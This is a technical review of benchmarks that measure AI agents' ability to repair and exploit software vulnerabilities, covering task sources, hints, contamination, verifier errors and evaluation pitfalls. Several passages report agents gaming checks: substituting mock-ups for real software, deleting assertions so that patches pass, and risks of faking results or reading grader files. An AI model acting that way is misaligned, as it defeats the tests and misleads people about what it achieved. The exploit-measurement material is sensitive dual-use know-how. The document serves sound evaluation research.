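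Epoch's general Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The Cyber-ECI uses a modified version of this method. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch also adjusted for impossible tasks by treating 65% as a perfect score. A model that succeeded on half of the tasks would therefore score 77%.

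On this index, the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models equal, partly because they used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview and partly because many of the benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between them.

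Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to measure the best models, so it looked at published vulnerabilities instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a data-transfer library that AI tools had already searched repeatedly, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

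Epoch AI concluded that exploitation had improved greatly and that the gain in finding was unclear. This does not show that exploitation improved more than finding, because the two conclusions rest on different evidence, one on benchmarks and the other on public records and company reports. The two skills also overlap. Several users reported few false positives from Mythos Preview, and Epoch attributes this partly to the model's skill at building exploits, since a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

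### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

It is tempting to subtract an exploit score from a repair score and call the result a defensive advantage. For Codex CLI with o3 this gives 42.5 points, and for GPT-5.3-Codex in EVMbench it gives about minus 30. A simple model from educational testing shows what is wrong with the calculation. If p is the share of tasks that an agent passes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = skill − difficulty

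The left side, called the log-odds, rises as p rises. Subtracting the equation for exploitation from the one for repair gives

log-odds gap = (repair skill − exploit skill) − (repair difficulty − exploit difficulty)

A large gap between an agent's repair score and its exploit score could mean that the agent is better at repair, or just that the repair tasks were easier. If two agents take the same pair of tests, however, subtracting one agent's gap from the other's cancels out the difference in task difficulty. BountyBench can therefore show that Claude Code leans more towards repair than the custom Claude agent does, but not that Claude Code is better at defence than at attack.

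The answer depends just as much on how success is defined. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 fifteen-minute matches in which two teams of Claude Sonnet 4 agents attacked each other's machines and defended their own, identical ones. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, and attackers gained access in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when they also had to keep every service running, and to 15.2% when they had to keep intruders out as well. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

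Balassone and colleagues present this as evidence against attackers having an advantage, but 46 cases are too few to show that the sides were equal. The defenders also had administrator access, while the attackers started with only a network address. Two of the authors are from Alias Robotics, which makes the harness they tested.

Even a fair comparison of repair and exploit scores would not give the chance of a break-in. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, a defender has a 90% chance of repairing each one, and an attacker has a 50% chance of exploiting each one that remains. The defender's score is 40 points higher, but the attacker still has a 5% chance of exploiting any given flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

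A study that wanted to compare the skills fairly would need to hold several things constant:

- **Flaws:** every flaw appears in both tasks, and there are enough flaws and repeated attempts to separate skill from luck.
- **Information:** both agents receive the same description of the flaw, or neither receives one.
- **Harness and budget:** both have tools suited to their task and the same limits on time and spending.
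- **Refusals:** the evaluator reports them separately for each task, or uses a version of the model cleared for security work in both.
- **Success:** patches face several attack tests that the agent has not seen, as well as functionality tests, and neither task gives partial credit.

Repair and exploitation would still be different tasks, and one might be inherently harder. But researchers could then count the flaws that an agent can exploit but not repair, and the reverse. BountyBench comes closest to this design because it uses the same 40 flaws for both tasks. Its run logs are public, so anyone could do this count for its eight agents, although the differences in information and refusals would remain.

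## What do the benchmarks ask an agent to do, and what do they tell it first?

In EVMbench, the repair rate more than doubled when agents received hints about where to look, so a repair score means little unless readers know what the agent received at the start. Benchmark designers also choose where the flaws come from and which languages and weaknesses to include, and each of these choices has drawbacks.

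### Where the flaws come from

The CVE catalogue is the most obvious source of tasks, because its flaws occurred in released software and many have published fixes. *PATCHEVAL* started with 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025. Security researchers read each fix and removed changes unrelated to the flaw. They then spent up to two hours trying to reproduce each flaw. They succeeded with 192 of the 442 CVEs that had a public PoC, and with only 38 of the other 558. These 230 CVEs are the benchmark's runnable tasks, which exclude most flaws that are slow to reproduce.

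*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 Python tasks, drawn only from CVEs where the project's own developers added a test that reveals the flaw when they fixed it. Every task therefore has an attack test written by people who knew the code, but this selection probably favours well-tested projects.

*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 5 to 24 hours for an expert to reproduce one CVE by hand, and presents a team of AI agents that takes 48 minutes on average. One agent collects information about the flaw, and another writes the task description, the tests and a reference fix. A third builds the environment without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it cannot fake the expected results. Other agents then check that the flaw is present before the fix and gone after it.

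Of 499 tasks that the system reported as finished, 187 failed a manual check, including 94 in which the agents had used a mock-up instead of the real software. The researchers built LiveCVEBench from reproductions that passed. It has 190 tasks from 153 repositories, and more than a quarter of the tasks need several connected services, such as a web application and its database.

Crashes found by fuzzing are easier to check, because a sanitizer reports whether the crash still happens. The 920 tasks in CyberGym-E2E come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects. But such crashes come from a narrow range of flaws, mostly memory errors. *AgenticRepair* (2026) raises another objection, that datasets such as CyberGym start the program from an artificial fuzz target instead of its real interface. A fuzz target is a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's input straight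 to one part of a program. On the file server, it might call the preview handler directly with a very long file name. If the web server in front of that handler rejects long names, the agent would be repairing a crash that no visitor could cause.

A designer who wants flaws without a published fix can inject them. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved old fuzzing crashes in C and C++ into newer code. It is also designed to stop agents from patching only the place where the program crashes. In one example, from mruby, a version of the Ruby language, a wrong constant sometimes kept the compiler from packing a long list of arguments into an array. Another part of the program then crashed when it read an ordinary value as an array. The developers corrected the compiler, but an AI agent only added a check where the program crashed.

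PatchBench therefore uses only flaws whose proper repair lies outside the crash trace, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. The researchers also measured how far apart the two places were:

ρ = |P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|

C is the set of functions in the crash trace, and P is the set of functions active when the program first reaches the code that the developers repaired. If each set has three functions and the sets share one, there are five different functions and ρ is 1/5. The researchers kept flaws with ρ of at most 1/2.

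PatchBench transplants a flaw by reversing the developers' fix in the newest version of the project where the reversal still works. It then renames variables, rearranges loops and makes other changes so that the old fix no longer fits. The flaws were once real, but the code around them is therefore partly artificial. Each of the 213 tasks has a reference patch written by hand.

ZeroDayBench (Lau and colleagues, 2026) also injects flaws based on CVEs into real projects. It has only 22 tasks, according to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, but it varies how much information the agent gets.

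In *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write the entire program. They research a type of weakness, design an application around it, plan the attacks, write the code, including its flaws, and review the result. A task costs about $0.64 to make, so a designer can replace old tasks cheaply. The 353 tasks in the main experiment are small, with a median of 1,009 lines of code in 28 files. Experts rated them 4.1 out of 5 for realism, the lowest of their ratings.

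A designer who generates tasks can also decide how hard they are. In a test with 30 matched sets of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.0% of the easy versions, 27.3% of the medium ones and 13.3% of the hard ones. SecProbe uses agents' results to choose what to generate next, with a model close to the one that explained why repair and exploit scores cannot be subtracted:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × (skill − difficulty)

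The information a task gives about an agent's skill is a² × p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of passing and a is how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. It is greatest when p is one half. SecProbe adds tasks at skill levels where it has many agents but little information. It reached its target precision with 244 tasks, compared with 328 when it generated tasks at random. This is an efficient way to compare agents, but the resulting pass rate does not estimate the share of flaws in ordinary software that an agent could repair.

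| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the flaws | What the agent receives besides the code | Languages | CWEs | OWASP categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PATCHEVAL* | 230 | Public CVEs | Description of the flaw; in one setting, also the vulnerable functions | 3 | 39 | 7 |
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | Public CVEs | Bug report | 14 | 74 | 9 |
| Vul4Py | 100 | Public CVEs | CVE identifier, files and line numbers | 1 | 60 | 7 |
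| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Fuzzing crashes | Nothing, in the end-to-end setting | 2 | Not reported | 1 |
| PatchBench | 213 | Old fuzzing crashes moved into newer, altered code | PoC and sanitizer report | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| ZeroDayBench | 22 | Injected into real projects | Five levels of information | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| SecProbe | 353 | Injected into generated programs | Specification of the software | 6 | 151 | At least 5 |
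| CWE-bench | 250 | Injected into real projects | Threat model | 8 | 185 | 10 |

The counts of OWASP categories come from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, whose own benchmark is in the last row. They count C and C++ as two languages.

The best published results are 23.0% on PATCHEVAL, 42.3% on LiveCVEBench (Claude Opus 4.5), 41% on Vul4Py (OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4), 59.2% on PatchBench (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) and 28.3% on SecProbe (GLM-5.3). These figures do not show which benchmarks are harder, because the models span more than a year of rapid progress and some graders are stricter than others.

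### Have the models already seen the fixes?

Models learn from public code, which includes the fixes for many CVEs. An agent may therefore repair a flaw from memory, a problem known as training-data contamination. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers have to look for signs of contamination in the agents' patches and scores.

Shen and colleagues compared agents' patches with the developers' original fixes. Simple text matching would be misled by a new comment or a reworded error message, so they removed comments, replaced literal values with placeholders and kept added lines separate from deleted ones. Their score is

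similarity = 0.3T + 0.3K + 0.2S + 0.2D

where T measures matching sequences of code, K does the same with more weight on the language's keywords, S compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how data passes between variables. They treated any patch scoring above 0.75 as memorised. In a sample they checked by hand, this threshold produced no false alarms.

The researchers applied the measure to 300 tasks from SEC-bench. Three models that saw only the vulnerable code and its immediate surroundings wrote patches above the threshold in 11% of cases on average. When the same models worked as agents with the whole repository, the share rose to 25%. The researchers suggest that the additional context helps a model recall the fix. It could also help the model work out the same fix, since there are few sensible ways to add a missing length check.

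The share fell almost to zero on PatchBench, as one would expect if the earlier matches came from memory. But PatchBench also leaves out flaws that can be repaired where the program crashes, and those may have the most obvious fixes.

Memorised fixes seem to have added little to the agents' scores. When a patch only had to stop the supplied PoC, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks and 97.2% of the PatchBench tasks. Moving and altering the flaws made almost no difference, although a small effect would be hard to see so close to 100%. The agent's final PatchBench score was much lower, at 59.2%, because the grading was stricter.

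Luo, Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing each model's results on LiveCVEBench tasks from CVEs published before and after its release. Nearly every model did worse on the later ones. They attribute this to the models knowing the older projects better, even if they had not memorised the fixes. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after 6.4 steps on earlier CVEs and 10.3 on later ones. The later flaws may also have been harder or of different types.

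When a benchmark injects new flaws into an existing project, the agent cannot recall a published fix, but familiarity with the project may still help it find the right file quickly. It might also recall the original code and notice what has changed. Generated programs avoid both problems until someone publishes them and they enter training data.

New CVEs also become less useful for testing as models are trained on more recent data. The website for *LiveCVEBench*, from HIT-SCIR-LACG and Kuaishou Technology, describes the benchmark as free of contamination because it adds CVEs published after the models' training cutoffs. But the 190 tasks in the paper come from CVEs published in 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen the fixes. The claim holds only if the maintainers keep adding tasks and evaluators test new models on the new ones.

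### What the agent is told

In the file server example, the starting information changes which skill is tested. If the agent receives only a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and what they must not be able to do, it knows that anyone on the internet may request files from `/srv/shared` and that no visitor may read anything else on the machine. It has to realise that file names are a risk, find all three handlers and decide when it has searched enough. This tests auditing, so an agent that writes excellent patches would still fail if it never opened the archive code.

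A bug report gives the agent a symptom. A user might write, "I asked for a preview of `../notes.txt` and got a file from outside the shared folder." The agent can send the same request to confirm the problem. This kind of report tests diagnosis, because the agent has to trace the symptom to the missing check and realise that downloads and archives have the same fault. LiveCVEBench uses such reports, written in the first person, instead of technical descriptions of the flaw.

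An agent given the files and line numbers from the developers' fix can skip most of that work. It sees one location in each of the three handlers, so it also knows how many places need repair. It only has to write a check that blocks every path that leads outside the folder and still lets visitors fetch legitimate files. This tests secure coding, and a perfect score would not show whether the agent could have found the flaw.

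In Vul4Py, the models run without tools received line numbers of this kind and the CVE identifier. The identifier is also a hint, because a model trained on text about that CVE may reproduce the fix.

Repair was still hard for the models of 2025 when they knew where the flaw was. *PATCHEVAL* gave them the vulnerable functions, a description of the flaw and an example of an earlier repair, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completely repaired only 52 of the 230 tasks. In Vul4Py, Claude Sonnet 4 had the line numbers but had to write each patch in a single reply, and it repaired only four of the 100 flaws.

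The two benchmarks gave different results on how much tools helped. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41 of the Vul4Py flaws inside OpenHands, a harness that let it run code and revise its work. In *PATCHEVAL*, running Gemini 2.5 Pro in the SWE-Agent harness raised the total only from 52 to 53, at about 50 times the cost, and two other harnesses lowered it.

The tasks may explain the difference. *PATCHEVAL* gave models without tools only the functions that needed repair, whereas Vul4Py gave them whole files and required a patch in a strict format. The developers' fixes in Vul4Py were also large, with a median of 65 changed lines, so a model had many chances to make a mistake in its single reply. The benchmarks also used different models, so neither result shows how much tools help in general.

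Hints can also mislead. A PoC comes with a crash trace, which shows where the program failed but not necessarily where the fault is. In 92 of the SEC-bench tasks, the developers had fixed the fault outside the crash trace. Shen and colleagues found that 64% of the patches Codex wrote for these tasks stopped the PoC but changed a function on the trace anyway.

The cleanest way to measure how much a hint helps is to give agents the same flaws with different amounts of information and grade every patch the same way. EVMbench did this for smart contracts, and ZeroDayBench's five levels of information allow the same kind of comparison for ordinary software. But ZeroDayBench has only 22 tasks, so each one changes a score by 4.5 percentage points, and small differences between levels could easily be due to chance.

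SecProbe's failures give a rough idea of how much hints could help. Luo, Huang and colleagues sorted 253 unsuccessful attempts by their main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Repaired some affected places and missed others | 37.9% |
| Misunderstood the flaw or looked in the wrong place | 22.9% |
| Missed a rule of the application, such as who may do what | 20.6% |
| Broke something that had worked | 9.5% |
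| Other or unclear | 9.1% |

A complete list of faulty lines would mainly help with the top two causes, which together account for about 61% of the failures. Some of those agents would still have written a bad patch, and the list might have prevented a few of the other failures. But many of the problems came from misunderstanding what the application was supposed to allow, which agents could not have learned from line numbers.

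### Which languages and weaknesses are covered

The type of weakness limits what a designer can tell the agent, because only flaws that cause crashes come with a crash report. Benchmarks built on crashes therefore tend to use only C and C++ code, and both PatchBench and CyberGym-E2E cover one of the ten OWASP categories.

*PATCHEVAL* chose Go, JavaScript and Python because they were widely used, accounted for many CVEs and were rarely covered by earlier benchmarks with runnable tests. It also required each type of weakness to have more than 100 CVEs and to be possible in all three languages, which favours common flaws over those specific to one language. The paper's headline figure of 65 CWEs refers to all 1,000 vulnerabilities, while the 230 runnable tasks cover 39 CWEs.

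LiveCVEBench follows new CVEs more closely. PHP was the most common language among the CVEs its designers tried to reproduce, because many were in plugins for WordPress, a system for building websites. About a tenth of the final tasks involve AI software, a category its designers found in recent CVEs but not in existing benchmarks.

A benchmark can cover many CWEs and still have too few tasks to measure skill on each one. Of the 60 CWEs in Vul4Py, 42 appear in only one task. SecProbe has 151 CWEs, but none appears in more than eight tasks. Broad coverage makes the overall score less dependent on any one kind of flaw, but a company that cares mainly about path traversal would learn little from the six path traversal tasks in Vul4Py.

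The mix of languages can also decide which model scores higher. In *PATCHEVAL*, with the vulnerable functions supplied, DeepSeek-V3 repaired 41 flaws and o3 repaired 40, but DeepSeek-V3 repaired more in JavaScript (21 to 13) and o3 repaired more in Go (20 to 15). Each model had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences are probably luck.

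## How does a benchmark decide that a patch is correct?

On PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38 points lower under full grading than when its patches only had to stop the supplied PoC. The patches were the same, so the whole difference came from how each grading defined a correct patch.

A patch to a file server is correct only if the server handles every possible request properly, whereas a single stolen file is enough to prove that an attack worked. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that blocking one known attack is weak evidence that a patch is correct, because a variant may still work or the patch may have disabled the whole feature.

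The usual rule, R = S × F, deals with both problems by requiring a patch to pass the attack tests (S) and the functionality tests (F), so its accuracy depends on the quality of those tests.

### Four patches for the file server

Suppose the PoC is a request to the download handler for `../test.txt`, a harmless file just outside the shared folder. Four agents submit patches:

- One agent makes the download handler resolve the full path and refuse anything outside `/srv/shared`, but leaves the preview and archive handlers alone.
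- Another adds the same check to all three handlers.
- A third disables downloads altogether, so that every handler refuses every request.
- The last makes all three handlers refuse any name containing `../test.txt`. A request for `../notes.txt` still works.

Only the patch that adds the path check to all three handlers is right. Whether a verifier can tell depends on its tests:

| Tests in the verifier | One handler fixed | All three fixed | Downloads disabled | One string filtered |
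|---|---|---|---|---|
| The PoC | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The PoC, and a normal download | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| The PoC sent to all three handlers, and normal use of each | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Several attack strings sent to all three handlers, and normal use of each | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong patch and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one. The verifier in the last row makes neither error here, but it would accept a filter that blocked only the strings that the verifier tests.

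*SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, lists three conditions for a good patch: it fixes the flaw, preserves the program's functionality and adds no new flaw. The benchmark's rule for passing a patch has no separate check for new flaws, so a patch that introduces one passes unless an existing test exposes it.

### Rerunning the PoC

The simplest verifier reruns the original PoC. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a repair as successful only if the PoC fails against the patched program. It runs the PoC in two containers that differ only in the patch, one with the vulnerable code and one with the patched code. The benchmark contains 23 CVEs, narrowed down from an initial 449 in Python projects.

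Wang and colleagues argue that a real attack is better evidence than unit tests, which can pass while the flaw remains. One of their examples is PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, where an incomplete fix later let attackers run code. This is a good reason to test S with real attacks, but their criterion doesn't include F, so on its own it would accept the patch that disables downloads.

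The best of the 12 models tested in 2025 repaired five of the 23 flaws, and the average was about 7%. These scores are now out of date. Most of the failures happened because the model looked for the flaw in the wrong place, not because the grading was strict.

A PoC can also be faulty. *ExploreRepair* (2026) leaves out five of the 40 flaws in an older benchmark, VulnLoc+, because the tests meant to reveal them passed before any repair. An agent that changed nothing would have been credited with fixing all five. Benchmark authors can catch this by confirming that the unpatched program fails the test and a reference fix passes it.

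### Unit tests, old and new

Most projects already have unit tests, which a benchmark can use as a version of F with little extra work, but they are not always available. *ExploreRepair* found both a PoC and a unit-test suite for only 176 of the 230 runnable tasks in *PATCHEVAL*, and the test code for seven of those did not compile.

In Vul4Py, 119 patches stopped the attack, and 104 of them also passed the project's functionality tests. Bui and colleagues compared those 104 with the developers' fixes and judged 98 to be equivalent. The other six left out conditions that the developers had handled but no test covered. That is a low rate of false acceptance, but Vul4Py includes only flaws that the developers had written a test to expose, so its tests are probably better than most.

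Developers usually wrote the existing tests before they knew about the flaw, so those tests rarely specify what the program should do with the input that triggers it. When maintainers fix a flaw, they often add a test that does. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, measured how often generated patches fail these newer tests. They collected 209 flaws from 20 C and C++ projects and ran three repair systems on them, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times per flaw. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the tests that maintainers had added with the real fix.

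One of the flaws was in PHP's `range()` function, which lists the values between two endpoints. A call with the number 9.9 and the text "0" crashed PHP because the code treated the number as text. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition, and the call now returns ten numbers counting down from 9.9. A repair system instead made PHP raise an error if either endpoint was not text. This stopped the crash and broke no existing test, but it made this legitimate call fail. The maintainers' new test detected the failure by comparing the output with the ten expected numbers.

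Yu and colleagues attribute 54% of the 1,250 failures to patches that violated the program's specification, as in the PHP case. They classify another 41% as misunderstanding the cause, because the patch changed a different function from the one the maintainers had changed. That inference is often fair, but a patch in another function can be correct. Some of the tests compare exact error messages, so a few of the 1,250 patches may have been wrongly rejected.

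The new tests also accepted some wrong patches. The researchers read the 1,702 patches that passed and found that 74% were equivalent to the maintainers' fix. Most of the rest worked but were slower or clumsier. However, 172 patches (10%) bypassed a check, for example by deleting an assertion, a line that stops the program if something that should be true is false. If all of these judgements are right, 1,422 of the original 2,952 patches (48%) were wrong.

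Both models date from spring 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The share that failed the new tests also varied with the harness. With Claude Sonnet 4, it was 32% in SWE-Agent and 50% in San2Patch.

### Searching for more attacks

Fuzzing can supply new attack tests when maintainers have written none. The verifier in Meta's AutoPatchBench reruns the input that caused the original crash, then fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes using the same fuzz target that first exposed the flaw.

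Passing ten minutes of fuzzing turned out to be weak evidence that a patch is correct. Security experts examined 44 patches by Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick that had passed this test, and accepted only five. One explanation, from Shen and colleagues, is that an ordinary fuzzer tries to reach as much of the program as possible and doesn't focus on the flaw the patch is meant to fix.

PatchBench adds a directed fuzzer that starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the program, and then branches off. The fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing in the same time. The verifier keeps inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the version with the reference fix, and runs them against every agent's patch. With these inputs added, the share of tasks on which Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the crash fell from 97.2% to 81.7%.

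Testing every agent's patches on the same inputs makes the comparison fair, but nobody chose those inputs to probe the weak points of a particular patch. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair method that looks for a way round each accepted patch and repairs the program again if it finds one. On 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java, the method found a way round accepted patches in 41% of runs. A benchmark that graded patches this way would be harder to pass with an incorrect patch, but it would also contain more attack material, even if the agent under test never had to write an attack.

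### Comparing behaviour with the reference fix

Fuzzing also produces many harmless inputs, which a verifier can use to test F. In this method, called differential testing, the verifier sends each input to the agent's version of the program and to a version with the reference fix, then looks for differences. On the file server, it might download `report.pdf` from both versions and compare the files.

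AutoPatchBench compares the agent's patched program with the developer's as they run. The agent and the developer may have changed different functions, so the verifier traces the calls that lead to each change and finds where the two chains meet. It then compares arguments, return values and local variables just above that point. It runs each input three times and ignores any value that differs between those runs.

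In Meta's first study, models produced a patch that stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but only 5–11% passed both the fuzzing and the comparison. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and they worked in a simple harness that could change only one function, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparison between the verifier and the experts is still informative. It covers the 44 patches that survived fuzzing:

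| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 5 | 0 |
| Experts reject | 7 | 32 |

The verifier agreed with the experts on 37 of 44 patches (84%), but rejecting every patch would have produced agreement on 39. Seven of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong. It accepted all five correct patches, but with so few, a verifier that wrongly rejected one correct patch in three would still accept them all about 13% of the time.

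Shen and colleagues object that two programs can behave identically while their internal values differ, so Meta's method may reject good patches. PatchBench compares what the program has produced once it has finished with an input, such as decoded values or generated files. This is one of three semantic checks, which test whether the program still does what it should. These are the average results for 11 agents:

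| Check | Average share passed |
|---|---|
| Original PoC no longer causes a crash | 83.1% |
| No crashing input, including the PoC, triggers the sanitizer | 65.9% |
| Harmless inputs trigger no sanitizer errors | 95.7% |
| Harmless inputs give the same output as with the reference fix | 75.5% |
| Unit tests pass | 79.9% |
| All checks | 45.3% |

The sanitizer check on harmless inputs partly covers the missing condition in the S × F rule, because it can reveal a new memory flaw. Few patches failed this check, but many more changed the program's output. In assimp, a library for reading 3D models, Claude Code stopped an overflow by rewriting a loop with a new counter, but this also changed the number of faces in the resulting model. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, the repair system Buttercup stopped the PoC by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted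 connections. Like disabling downloads on the file server, this removed a feature to block the attack.

Without the output comparison, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 points higher on average. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none had fixed the vulnerability, so the check had not been too strict in those cases. They also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check fixed only part of the cause. Deducting these would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

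Differential testing also depends on a correct reference fix. *SoK* cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to remove the flaw completely and 5% adding a new one. Shen and colleagues therefore checked every developer fix by hand. They discarded tasks whose fix did not address the cause and removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes.

A patch that behaves differently from a sound reference may still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems. Differential tests flagged 260 as behaving differently from the reference. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. In some of these cases, nobody had specified what the program should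 do.

### Asking a language model

An expert who reads a patch can work out whether it removes the cause of the vulnerability. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such reviews as usually reliable but too slow for large numbers of patches. A language model can read patches much faster.

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model's verdicts on 115 patches with the consensus of human raters, who accepted 44 and rejected 71. The model disagreed with them on 25 patches, 22 of which it wrongly accepted. More than a third of the 63 patches it accepted were therefore wrong, which would make it a poor final grader. But it rejected only three correct patches, so it could save reviewers time by removing bad patches before they start.

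The people did not find the task easy either. They initially disagreed on 34 patches, including 14 of the 22 that the model wrongly accepted. Some of the model's other mistakes were more obvious, such as overlooking a requirement in the written criteria.

Using several models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each independently accept 20% of wrong patches, all three will accept the same wrong patch less than 1% of the time, but if they all overlook the same things, the figure stays at 20%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite work by Deininger and Slany (2026) showing that language-model judges can agree with one another while disagreeing with checks that run the program. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a patch works. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used panels of judges to find faults in their verifiers, but used tests for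 scoring.

### When the verifier rejects a right patch

A safe patch can fail an attack test that requires a specific response the agent was never told to produce. For example, the reference fix for the file server might answer a request for `../test.txt` with "403 Forbidden", while an agent's patch answers with "404 Not Found". Both patches keep the file safe, but the agent's patch fails if the test accepts only a 403.

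Tests can reject correct patches as well as accept wrong ones. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* calls PoC reruns, existing tests and fuzzing "complete but not sound", meaning that correct patches pass but some wrong ones do too. But a May 2026 correction to *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Python CVEs called CVE-Bench, reports that five of the benchmark's security tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the expected ones. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven points. The ranking stayed the same, but differences between model families that might previously have been due to chance became statistically significant.

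A correct patch may also fail the functionality tests because it affects an unrelated test, as Bui and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 15 patches that stopped the attack in Vul4Py but failed the functionality tests may therefore have been correct.

*Decided or Open?* (2026) proposes a way to look for false rejections in old results without running any code. Models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly. If the benchmark is sound and the fix lies entirely within the code that the model replaced, such a copy must pass. The share of these copies recorded as failures therefore estimates how often the verifier rejects correct patches. The estimate is probably too low, because a verifier is less likely to reject a copy of the developer's fix than any other correct patch.

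Both kinds of error affect the final score. If c is the share of an agent's patches that are right, r the share of right patches that the verifier rejects, and a the share of wrong patches that it accepts, then

measured score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

With c at 50% and both error rates at 10%, the measured score is exactly 50%, even though the verifier has misjudged one patch in ten. The errors also make agents look more alike. For two agents facing the same error rates,

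measured gap = (1 − r − a) × true gap

If the tests reject 10% of correct patches (r) and accept 20% of incorrect ones (a), agents that correctly repair 80% and 50% of the flaws score 76% and 55%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21. This may be why the differences in CVE-Bench became clearer after its author corrected the tests.

The second formula assumes that the verifier accepts incorrect patches at the same rate for every agent, which is doubtful if some agents more often write patches that merely suppress the crash. On PatchBench, with both models running in the OpenHands harness, GPT-5 stopped the original PoC in 96.2% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 77.9%. Under the full grading, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly higher, at 44.1% to GPT-5's 42.3%.

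## What besides repair skill moves a score?

An agent can pass without repair skill, for example by copying the published fix, because even an error-free verifier grades only the final patch. A skilled agent can also fail because a safety filter stopped it or its harness ran out of time. Two evaluators can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same flaws.

### Nine pitfalls

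In a study from October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University measured how much such conditions matter. They collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects: 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Each bug came with a PoC, the project's existing tests, and the tests that the maintainers added when they fixed it. The researchers kept a bug only if the real fix passed all of these. From their experiments and the failures they ran into, they identified nine pitfalls:

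| Pitfall | How it moves the score |
|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | An agent that knows the right commands can check its patch after every edit. |
| Internet access | The agent can look up the published fix. |
| File permissions | Loose permissions expose the grader's files. Tight ones can stop the agent from installing what it needs to build the program. |
| Time limits and hidden harness behaviour | The agent runs out of time for reasons unrelated to its ability. |
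| Clashing tests | The agent and the grader edit the same test file, and the grading step breaks. |
| What the grader checks | A PoC alone accepts patches that only suppress the crash. |
| Form of the PoC | A readable program tells the agent more than a binary file does. |
| Project history | Recorded code changes may include the fix. |
| Mix of languages | The other pitfalls affect some languages more than others, so the average depends on the mix. |

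The researchers tested several of these by holding the bugs, the model (Claude Sonnet 4) and the harness (OpenCode) constant and changing what the agent received:

| Bugs | What the agent received besides the code and bug report | Stopped the PoC | Passed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | Nothing | 72.0% | 28.0% |
| C/C++ | Build and test instructions | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| C/C++ | Instructions and a PoC file | 92.0% | 36.0% |
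| Go | Nothing | 72.6% | 40.3% |
| Go | Build and test instructions | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Go | Instructions and the PoC's source code | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| Rust | Nothing | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| Rust | Build and test instructions | 84.0% | 56.0% |

Instructions alone added 20 points on the C and C++ bugs. Nearly all Go and Rust projects build with the same one or two commands, which any capable agent knows, whereas each C or C++ project has its own build setup. That difference plausibly explains the gain, but the 20 points come from only five bugs, with one run per condition. Even if those were the only results that changed between the two runs, all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time.

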